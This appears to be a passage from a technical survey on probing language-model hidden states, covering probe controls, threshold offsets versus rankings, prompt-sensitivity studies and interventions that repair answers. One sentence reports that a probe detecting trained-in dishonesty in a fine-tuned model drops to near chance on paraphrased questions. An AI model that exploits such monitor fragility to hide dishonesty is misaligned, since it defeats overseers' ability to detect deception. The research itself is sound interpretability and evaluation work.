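Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a random-label task is a lookup table of words, which makes the task unlike real language tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probe read a model with random parameters. Accuracy on the control therefore depends partly on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

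Studies of correctness often shuffle the real labels instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them only among hidden states at the same position in the model's written reasoning, so a probe can't beat the control just because some positions have higher success rates than others. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another.

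A probe can pass this test and still detect only information that is plain from the text itself. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Their AUC fell to 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. On short chat messages with the real labels, their median AUC was about 0.83, but a classifier based only on word frequencies reached 0.89. Answer length can be a similar clue, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer and that length alone often detects them as well as more complex methods do.

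The question itself can also help predict whether the model will answer correctly. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), probes that read hidden states before the model answered separated known facts from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, while question length or subject popularity gave at most 0.60. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), however, hidden states predicted correctness at most about three points better than the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise.

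These results are compatible. The probes with the high AUCs only had to separate clear successes from complete failures, and their baselines used one feature at a time. The less favourable study included a baseline that used each question's category, and the model's success rate ranged from 20% to 62% across categories. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states added little across questions but helped to distinguish two answers to the same question.

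Even a probe that reads more than the text may find information that the model does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it affects the output. Researchers have to edit the hidden states to test for an effect.

The main controls each test a different explanation for a probe's success:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
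|---|---|
| Random or shuffled labels | The probe memorized its training examples |
| Held-out topics or problem structures | The probe recognized a kind of question from its training |
| A classifier that sees only the text | The clue was visible in the question or answer |
| A probe on another model's hidden states | Some questions are easier for every model |
| The model's own logit margin | The information had already reached the output |

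A linear probe on the final hidden state can find information missing from a particular pair of logits, such as those for YES and NO, but not information missing from the full set of logits. The readout computes every logit from that state, and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has numbers, so the full set normally determines the state, apart from rounding. A probe on a middle layer can also find information that later layers discard or make harder to read.

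### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared a probe with a pair of logits on a task that has exact labels and one-word answers. They used 600 logical arguments, built from 30 proof structures and 20 topics. Each prompt listed the premises, proposed a conclusion and asked whether it followed (YES or NO). Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed a statement, such as by adding "not". A subtler one swapped "application" and "module" in a sentence about which builds and which counts as tested.

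Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Half the conclusions were false, so its accuracy was 50%. The table shows how well different sources of information separated the true conclusions from the false ones.

| Source | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.500 |
| A general-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
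| The model's YES–NO logit margin | 0.887 |
| A linear probe on its hidden states | 0.964 |

The margin needed no training. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures. The probe reached an AUC of 0.90 on 73 false conclusions that used the same words as the true ones, apart from a few changes of grammatical form, so it wasn't just detecting unusual words.

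Part of the probe's success came from judging whether a conclusion sounded plausible. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, although nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without its premises. It did especially well on negated sentences, at 0.933. On conclusions that only swapped who did what, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model must have used the premises in those cases. Plausibility may also help the logit margin, so the margin's 0.887 is not a pure measure of logical ability.

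### How a misplaced threshold hides a good ranking

The margin here is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, regardless of which answer is right. With greedy decoding between the two words, the model answers YES when the margin is above zero. The invented margins below show how a model can rank conclusions well and still give useless answers.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.6 |
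|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| True | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| True | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| False | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| False | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| False | 2.0 | YES | NO |

The true conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But all six margins are positive, so the model is right only half the time. Moving the threshold to 2.6 makes five of the six answers correct without changing the ranking.

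The *threshold offset* measures how far the margins, taken together, sit to one side of the threshold:

offset = (mean margin − threshold) / standard deviation of the margins

In the example, the mean is 2.83 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so the mean is 5.4 standard deviations from zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 4.6. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

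Changing the temperature could not have done this, because it never changes the sign of a margin. Even at a temperature of 1, sampling with a margin of 2.0 gives YES 88% of the time. The offset is already in the token probabilities, so the errors it causes do not come from decoding, even though a different rule for choosing the answer can correct many of them.

Placing the threshold at the median margin also gave 81% accuracy, without any labelled examples. This worked because exactly half of the conclusions were true. If 90% were true, a median threshold would produce NO half the time, and accuracy could not exceed 60%. Another method estimates the offset by replacing the real content with a meaningless placeholder. It reached only 55.9%, because the estimate depended heavily on which placeholder was used.

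Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, makes the same distinction. It calls the ability to separate two classes *sensitivity* and the position of the threshold the *criterion*. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion, H and F are the shares of true and false cases that receive a YES, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If a model always says YES, H and F are both 1, so z(H) and z(F) are both infinite and d′ is undefined. Researchers then need the logits to tell whether the model ranks the cases well.

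### Three diagnoses and what they predict

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | One fitted number, or a prompt that recentres the margins, repairs the answers |
| Signal missed by the readout | Near 0.5 | High | Neither repair works without access to the hidden states |
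| No detectable signal | Low | Low | Nothing works, because there is no signal to recover |

A model can have more than one of these problems. The new threshold corrected most of Qwen3-0.6B's errors, which supports the view that its threshold was misplaced. But the probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's, so the readout also missed part of the signal. For the 4B and 8B versions, the gap was only 0.010 and 0.008.

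The other two predictions are less certain. A new prompt changes the hidden states as well as the threshold, so it might help even when the readout misses the signal. A low probe AUC shows only that a linear probe detected little signal at the positions and layers tested. The model may still work out the answer if it can write down its reasoning.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible example of a signal that the readout misses. In a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer found the right value in 74% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. However, because only wrong answers were selected, another value always had a higher logit than the right one. The right value may still have been a close second, in which case the output probabilities would also contain information about it. To check this, researchers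 would have to compare the probe with the ranking of all candidate values by logit.

The three diagnoses also don't cover a reversed ranking. When Villuri and colleagues told the four-billion-parameter model to answer B for a valid conclusion and A otherwise, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 when the options were listed in one of the two orders. The margin ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round, which no threshold could correct. They attribute the failure to the link between the verdict and the arbitrary letters.

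Laubrock also found reversed rankings with ordinary labels, and argues that a misplaced threshold cannot explain them because moving it affects all cases alike. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In Apertus, an open model with eight billion parameters, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly before the model had learned to follow instructions, while the model's own True–False margin had an AUC of only about 0.27. After the model was trained on example dialogues, its margin also separated them perfectly.

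Results from another probe suggest what went wrong. Laubrock trained it on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the untuned model, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. The model's general truth signal apparently reflected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not".

### What happens when the prompt changes

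If a misplaced threshold causes most of the errors, changing the prompt should move the offset more than the ranking. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with 120 prompt configurations that varied the wording, answer labels and option order. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

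Some of this is arithmetic, because a test with equal numbers of true and false conclusions must give an accuracy near 50% when nearly all the margins fall on one side. The stronger evidence is that accuracy varied two to eight times as much across prompts as the margin's AUC did. Fitting a threshold for each configuration also removed most of the variation in accuracy. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points to 2.2.

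The threshold has to be refitted when the wording changes. A threshold fitted to one wording was 77–83% accurate on other wordings with similar offsets, but only 63–75% accurate when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. For Qwen3-0.6B, the offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also reordered the margins, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between those before and after, but this hardly improved the separation of true from false, so most of the accuracy gain came from recentring.

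Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins did as well, so the reasoning probably added new computation. The probe was about as accurate, at 89.8%, when it read the model's hidden states without written reasoning.

Instruction training did not create the offset. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 and answered YES almost every time, while the four-billion-parameter base model had almost no offset.

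### When a larger model gives no usable answer

A larger model can also lose correct answers by failing to reply YES or NO. Qwen3-8B's margins were well centred and had an AUC of 0.980, but its accuracy was 84.8%, below the 93.2% of the four-billion-parameter version. It wrote neither word in 113 of its 1,200 responses, and the researchers counted these as wrong. It was right in 93.7% of the others. Restricting the choice to the two words raised its overall accuracy to 94.3%.

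This loss comes from the format of the answer. If the 113 responses expressed the right verdict in other words, the scoring was wrong. If they gave no verdict, the model failed to produce an answer that could have been read from its YES and NO logits. The accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Researchers should check how many questions a probe gets wrong that the model answered correctly. The four-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and a probe gave the right verdict for 63% of them, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, which means it got about 22 more questions right than the model did, so it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model had answered correctly.

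### A task with no clues in the answer

Villuri and colleagues designed a task in which false answers would sound no less plausible than true ones. They described the moves of an ant on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the position alone gave no clue to the answer. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level.

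Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. The hidden states now gave a different picture depending on the length of the path.

| Task | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Mazes with 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Mazes with 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, both measures were close to chance, which fits the diagnosis of no detectable signal. The model had probably lost track of the ant. The near-chance result is also a useful check on the method, because a probe that always found a signal would be useless for diagnosis.

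The results for the shorter mazes fit less well with the researchers' conclusion that most of the supposedly hidden information is already in the output logits. The margin accounts for 83% of the probe's lead over chance on the logic questions (0.387 of 0.464), but only 43% on the shorter mazes (0.087 of 0.204). The readout missed more than half of the signal there, and a new threshold could not recover much.

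### When the answer's appearance gives it away

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion of an argument instead of judging one. They compared probes with a baseline built from ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With the four-billion-parameter model, the visible features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading. The hidden states reached 0.818 and 0.837, and combining them with the visible features did not improve on the visible features alone.

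These models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so many wrong answers were visibly incomplete. A probe trained on such answers may only have learned to recognize an unfinished sentence.

The method of grading can make this problem worse. A simpler program first graded the answers by checking for expected keywords. Longer answers tend to contain more keywords, so these labels partly measured appearance. With these labels, the probe reached 0.856 and the visible features 0.870, even on new kinds of arguments. When two stronger language models graded the answers strictly, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

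A probe's high score is not evidence that the hidden states contain knowledge about written answers until researchers have compared that score with what can be predicted from the text alone. The hidden states may still contain such knowledge.

### Does this explain hidden knowledge?

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions. Their measure, K, compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the answers rank. They also compared their probe with three output scores, which is one of the most important controls.

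An offset that varies between answers could still matter. If a model tends to rate familiar company names as correct, its self-judgment will favour "BMW" over "Volvo Buses" even when other information supports "Volvo Buses". The probe could learn to discount this bias during training, but the output scores would still contain it. *Inside-Out* also reports no baseline that was given only the text.

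The size of the disagreement depends on the model. In Villuri and colleagues' results, the probe's AUC was about 9% higher than the margin's on the logic questions and 20% higher on the shorter mazes. The relative gap in K was 14% for Llama but 57% for Gemma. The measures differ, since the AUC pools all questions, but the Llama gap looks compatible with the AUC results and the Gemma gap does not.

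The tasks may explain some of the difference. The logic questions are synthetic, the answers are one token long, and the models have at most eight billion parameters. More importantly, the prompt contains everything needed to judge a conclusion. Even the hidden states of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, separated the same true and false conclusions with an AUC of 0.990. Factual questions, by contrast, depend on what a particular model has stored. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states worked better than another model's on factual questions, but not on mathematics. This suggests that results from logic problems may not carry over to facts.

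A test on real facts in Laubrock's study comes closer to a direct comparison. The models judged 748 pairs of true and false statements, each pair with the same subject and relation. In the instruction-tuned versions of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.02 to 0.07 higher than that of the True–False margin. This suggests that most of the information the probe detects also reaches the output, at least when the model is shown a proposed fact. But the false statements were not the model's own mistakes, so they may have been easier to reject than "BMW" was for the Volvo question.

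A fairer experiment would give the output scores the same training as the probe. Researchers could take the questions from *Inside-Out*, with the wrong answers that each model produced, and ask the model to judge each answer with YES or NO. They would record the margin and the hidden states from the same run, then use the same training pairs to fit three scores:

- **A probe** that reads the hidden states.
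- **A corrected margin** that uses only output scores, including the margin the same answer receives after an unrelated question. This would reveal any general preference for familiar names.
- **A text classifier** that sees only the wording of the question and answer.

They would then compare K for the three scores on new questions that share no people or companies with the training set. If the corrected margin matched the probe, the information would already have reached the output, and the original gap would mostly reflect the probe's training. If the probe still clearly beat both other scores, the YES–NO readout would be missing knowledge that the hidden states contain. If the text classifier did as well as the probe, the experiment could not show that the probe had found any knowledge.

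The experiment should test several sizes of one model family on both logic and factual questions. On the logic questions, the probe's lead almost disappeared as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a large gap on factual questions. Testing one family on both would show whether that difference comes from the kind of question or from the model.

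## Is the internal representation unstable, or only the answer?

When a new wording changes a model's answer, the hidden states may no longer favour the right answer, or two answers may have scored so closely that a tiny shift reversed their ranking. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models changed their answer at least once across paraphrases on an average of 15–30% of multiple-choice questions. A model can even answer a factual question correctly six times in a row and then get it wrong under a new prompt.

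A model's representation of a fact is *unstable* if rephrasing the question without changing its meaning changes how strongly the hidden states favour the right answer over its main rival. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) formally states the ideal that a consistent model's confidence in an answer depends only on what the question means, so that confidence must be the same for two equivalent phrasings.

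### Ordinary movement of hidden states

Any new wording moves the hidden states, because they also carry information about the words themselves. Most of that movement may have no bearing on the answer. At the readout, the logit margin is:

margin = ⟨h, W(right) − W(rival)⟩

If a new wording moves the final hidden state h by Δh, the margin changes by ⟨Δh, W(right) − W(rival)⟩, so only movement along the direction W(right) − W(rival) affects the margin. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, and only the first affects the choice between Canberra and Sydney, so that the state (0.3, 2) gives Canberra a margin of 0.3. A new wording could move the state a distance of 7, to (0.3, 9), without changing the margin, while a move of only 0.4, to (−0.1, 2), would change the answer to Sydney.

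Distance between vectors is therefore a poor measure of instability. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, has the further problem that a few of the vectors' many numbers can largely determine it, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found in the language models of the time. In earlier layers, where the logit margin is not yet available, researchers can use a probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the rival.

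### Four combinations of signal and answer

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal stays the same** | The model treats the wordings alike, although it may be wrong every time | The cause lies after the point of measurement, or the wording moved the threshold and left the ranking almost intact |
| **Signal changes** | The right answer lost or gained support, but not enough to change the outcome, or later layers made up the difference | The representation may be unstable, and the change in signal is a possible cause of the error |

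*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) contains an example of each. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of a counting task whose correct answer was 10. They applied the readout early, to the hidden state entering layer 26, and recorded which number ranked first.

| Wording | Number ranked first before layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
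| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

The original wording and "how many" produce the same internal number but different answers. "Tally" produces the same answer as "how many", but with a different internal number. Both the number and the answer change between "how many" and "simple", and neither changes between "simple" and "list first", which both give wrong answers. Comparing answers alone would not have distinguished "how many" from "tally". However, the top-ranked number is a crude signal, since 10 may have been a close second under "tally".

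### When invented claims count as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues compared internal and outward stability on a larger scale, but they did it by changing which claims count as true. Their framework, P-StaT, appears in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025). It covers 21 open models and statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, it uses two kinds that are neither:

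- **Fictional statements** come from well-known stories, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."
- **Synthetic statements** use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

The researchers then relabelled one group of these statements as true and checked the effect on statements that really are true, such as "Surat is in India". To test the internal representation, they retrained a linear probe on hidden states with the new labels. To test the answers, they put 100 statements from the relabelled group before each question and asked the model whether a factual statement was true, false or neither. Each test gives a *retraction rate*, the share of factual statements accepted at the start that the probe or the model no longer accepted.

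The table gives median rates across the models. The researchers built two synthetic sets, one imitating the letter patterns of real statements and the other imitating those of fictional statements. They also ran a separate test on the fictional statements that are true within their stories.

| | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, after synthetic statements (two sets) | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |
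| Answers, after all fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Answers, after fictional statements true in their stories | 17% | 29% |
| Probe, after any relabelling | Below 2% | Below 8% |

Unfamiliar claims disrupted the answers more than familiar ones, though the pattern was weaker for medical treatments. Familiarity here refers to the added claims, not the truths being tested, although many of the retracted truths also involved rare or ambiguous terms. The researchers checked familiarity by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the words in the statements.

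The two tests are too different for the gap between the probe and the answers to show that only the answers are unstable. The internal test changed the training labels of other statements but not the hidden states of the tested truths. Real truths also kept the label "true", so a retrained probe would normally still accept them. In the test of answers, the 100 added statements could change the hidden states. They could also make the model more likely to answer "neither" for any statement, which would count as a retraction. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe to the hidden states that the model produces after reading the added statements.

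P-StaT shows that a page of unfamiliar claims can make a model stop endorsing facts it endorsed before, but it provides little evidence about the effect of paraphrases.

### Pictures that move the hidden states

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It kept each question fixed and shifted, scaled or rotated the image, or wrote text on it. It then compared how far the hidden states moved with the distance between randomly chosen images. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test, with about 3,500 images in each of four runs.

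| Change to the image | Trials in which the answer changed | Movement, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Added text | 19.2% | 77.7% |

Adding text moved the hidden states, on average, more than three-quarters as far as using a different picture would, yet the model kept its answer in about 81% of trials. Shifting the image barely moved the hidden states but still changed 6% of the answers. How far the hidden states move is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular answer will change.

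The 77.7% needs careful interpretation because the added text was a direction such as "Answer is X", which changed what the model was told. Random letters in the same boxes changed only 6.4% of answers, and empty boxes changed 4.3%. The researchers also took this measurement from the tokens of freely written answers, so part of the movement reflects different answer text, and the average includes trials in which the answer changed. At the prompt's last token, before the model wrote anything, cosine similarity to the original state still differed clearly, averaging 0.866 with added text and 0.989 after a shift. Neither figure measures whether support for the right answer weakened. The logit margin would be a better measure of that.

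Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found a similar pattern in text models with a method that needs only output scores. They removed words from a question in every combination and recorded v, the log odds of the right answer. For two words a and b, the *interaction* is the effect of having both, beyond their separate effects:

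I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

The model's full score is its score with every word removed plus the interactions of all sets of words. A score of 3 might therefore be 2 + 1 under one prompt template and 4 − 1 under another.

The study tested 50 open models with five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. An interaction counted as unstable if its sign reversed or its size more than doubled or fell by more than half. In the examples examined, 60–80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. When the answer changed, 3–7% of the strong interactions across the whole test remained stable.

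This is evidence that a model can reach the same answer by weighing the words differently. It isn't a direct measurement of hidden states, and some of the instability may arise only on unusual inputs, such as questions with half their words removed. The two studies also found different effects of model size. Larger text models had more stable interactions, but the share of answers that Gemma-3 changed when text was added rose from 20.3% at 4 billion parameters to 31.6% at 12 billion.

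### One extra word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a single word to the end of 900 questions and changed nothing else. The word was polite, insulting or random, such as "banana". Random words lowered the accuracy of all seven models, significantly for six. GPT-5-nano fell from 64.7% to 60.3% and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59.1% to 45.9%.

The models had to answer in one token with greedy decoding. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, so the drop depended heavily on the answer format.

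Shimgekar and colleagues examined the internals of three models with one to two billion parameters by replacing parts of each network with an approximation built from simpler features. They called the quarter of features whose activity varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter whose activity varied most "variant". On easy science questions, adding a random word raised the average activity of variant features by 155% and their estimated influence on the answer by 55%. The activity of core features fell by 32%, but this change was not significant.

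The rise in activity is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose variant features for how much their activity varied. Influence is a more independent measure, and its change differed little between groups. Averaged over the tests, influence changed by 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 49% for variant ones. The most active feature after "banana" was often one that responds to bananas, which is expected because a model should represent the words in its input. The study shows that extra words activate extra features, but not that the signal for the right answer became weaker.

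### Does the truth signal weaken?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured that signal more directly. They took true and false statements and added typos, changed the word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or translated them into French and Spanish. They fitted a new probe for each altered version, so a low score couldn't come from applying a probe to wording it had never been trained on.

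On simple, unaltered statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states had an AUC of at least 0.96. Their AUC fell as the altered text became less probable under the model. A score based on the model's output probabilities fell more steeply, so some of the signal that remained in the hidden states no longer reached the output. The pattern held across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although its strength varied greatly.

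The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. A correct answer to one wording therefore doesn't guarantee that the signal is robust to others. But Haller and colleagues did not check whether the model still answered those questions correctly once they were altered, so the results don't show where individual questions belong in the four-way table. Heavy typos can also remove information that any reader would need, and natural paraphrases may degrade the signal much less.

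Commercial models show the same contrast in their answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that word-level changes such as typos and odd spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points on average across six tests, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

### Separating wording from sampling

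If researchers sample one answer per wording, they can't tell a change caused by the wording from a random draw. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness into a part between questions and a part within them, and they note that their single run leaves sampling noise mixed into the second part. Several samples of each wording allow a further split. If p is the chance of a right answer under a given wording, then for one question:

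total variance = variance of p across wordings + average of p(1 − p)

The last term is the variation between samples. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time under half the wordings and 10% under the rest, while another is right 50% of the time under every wording.

| | 90% or 10%, depending on wording | 50% under every wording |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between wordings | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between samples | 0.09 | 0.25 |
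| Two samples of one wording differ in correctness | 18% | 50% |
| Answers to two random wordings differ in correctness | 50% | 50% |

The gap between the last two rows separates the two models, and it always equals twice the variance between wordings.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this design with four models, seven wordings per question and five samples of each wording at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came from SimpleQA, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Other language models checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and people agreed with those checks on 97–98% of 1,072 pairs.

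Answers to different wordings of a question disagreed significantly more often than repeated samples from the same wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right. On TruthfulQA, two samples from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time for the same wording and 17.2% of the time for different wordings. Half of that gap, 0.053, is the variance due to wording. The total within-question variance is 0.086, so wording accounted for about 62% of the variation and sampling for the rest.

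For open-ended requests, the prompt's wording seems to matter less. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.82 between responses to the same prompt and 0.78 between responses to paraphrases of it. These scores measure textual similarity, not correctness.

Small samples can exaggerate the effect of wording. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly under every wording, the success rates observed from five samples per wording will still have a variance of about 0.05 (0.25/5). Faghih and colleagues avoided this error by comparing rates of disagreement.

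### Adding the internal signal

The same design can test the representation if researchers also record the hidden states. At the end of the prompt, all samples of one wording share the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so any variation in the signal there comes from the wording. Researchers still need the samples to estimate how often each wording succeeds. Once the model starts writing out its reasoning, the states also differ between samples, so researchers have to separate the signal's variation due to wording from its variation due to sampling, as they do for the answers.

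The probe should be trained on other facts and other wordings. It would score "Canberra" and "Sydney" for each paraphrase of the Australian question, and the signal would be Canberra's lead over Sydney. Unrelated questions, reworded in the same styles, provide a baseline. Suppose a chatty wording cuts Canberra's lead from 1.2 to 0.3, a drop of 0.9. If chatty wordings cut the right answer's lead by 0.8 on average across 100 unrelated questions, Canberra's drop mostly reflects the style. If they cut it by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, Canberra's drop is four standard deviations above the average.

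A probe may fail on new wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe for trained-in dishonesty had an AUC above 0.999 on the original questions but only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases. Either the signal was missing from the paraphrases or the probe had learned features of the original phrasing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results from one unchanged probe alongside results from probes refitted to each condition. If only the unchanged probe fails, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, that is stronger evidence that the signal has weakened.

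Some probes are less fragile. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, and 17 times as much variance between right and wrong answers as between rewordings. But it reworded only the answers, and only by adding openings such as "Simply put". In *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), a probe's overall score varied by only about three points across ten sets of paraphrases, although scores for individual facts may have varied more.

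Even a well-measured drop in the signal may not have caused the wrong answer. If a typo turns "Australia" into "Austrlia", the model may retrieve facts about Austria and answer "Vienna". The signal for Canberra would fall and the answer would be wrong, but both would happen because the model misread the country's name.

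## Does changing the internal state repair the answer?

To test whether a signal in the hidden states affects the answer, researchers change it partway through the model's computation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and check the answer. As a control, they move the hidden state equally far in a random direction. If only the targeted edit restores the right answer, the signal affects the answer. If both edits restore it equally often, the right and wrong answers probably had such similar scores originally that any disturbance could change which one the model gave.

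*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by the evidence they need. Observations can show that a signal predicts an answer, while interventions can show that changing the signal changes answers, at least on the prompts tested. A successful intervention still does not prove that the model normally uses that signal to produce its answers, or explain a particular error. For instance, if a model asked for the capital of "Austrlia" misreads the name as Austria, pushing its internal state strongly enough towards "Canberra" will produce the right answer without correcting the misreading.

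### Read and write at the first token

Ruscio and Thompson apply this logic to the first token of an answer. *Read* measures whether researchers can pick out the right token from the middle layers, ahead of similar wrong answers. *Write* measures whether that token ranks first at the readout, ignoring tokens without a letter or digit. The right token ranks first when its logit margin over the strongest rival is positive.

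They tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Between 358 and 426 of these were failures, meaning that the expected first token did not rank first. Three readers then looked for the right token in the middle layers:

- **The logit lens** applies the model's own readout to a middle layer.
- **The tuned reader** first converts the middle state into an estimate of the final state, then applies the readout.
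- **The trained probe** learns from other questions to tell right first tokens from wrong ones.

A failure is *readable* if the right token's best score across these layers is higher than the best scores of up to eight wrong tokens. Each wrong token is the first token of another answer to the same kind of question, such as another person's birthplace.

| Reader | Failures that are readable, across eight models |
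|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| All three agree | 9.8–16.0% |
| Control probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9% |

A probe that guessed between the right token and eight wrong ones would choose correctly about 11% of the time, and the control probe scored close to that. The trained probe beat the control by 14–21 points in every model, so some failures carry a readable signal. However, a probe could also gain an advantage by learning which answers are common, such as the most frequent occupations, and the random-label control doesn't rule that out.

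Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the signal affects the output by removing the correct token's direction from the middle layer where the logit lens read it best. The final margin fell by 1.4–3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Part of this drop is automatic because each layer adds to the hidden state, so the removed direction stays missing unless a later layer puts it back.

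### Raising support for the right answer

The next edit acts on the final hidden state, just before the readout. Let u be the right token's output vector, scaled to length one. The *support* for the token is π = ⟨h, u⟩, and its logit is π times the original length of its vector. The edit raises or lowers the support to a target T, the median support for the right token when the model succeeds:

h′ = h + (T − π)u

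Suppose Canberra's output vector has length 2 and its support is 5, compared with the usual 7 in successful cases. Sydney's vector points partly in the same direction, so each unit of support added for Canberra also raises Sydney's logit by 0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Canberra | 5 | 7 |
| Canberra's logit | 10 | 14 |
| Sydney's logit | 12 | 13 |
| Margin | −2 | +1 |

The edit puts Canberra first. If Sydney's logit had started at 14, it would have risen to 15, and Sydney would still have won.

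| Edit | First tokens repaired, across eight models |
|---|---|
| Set the right answer's support to its usual level in successes | 83.0–92.2% |
| Set the rival's support to its usual level in successes | 2.6–7.6% |
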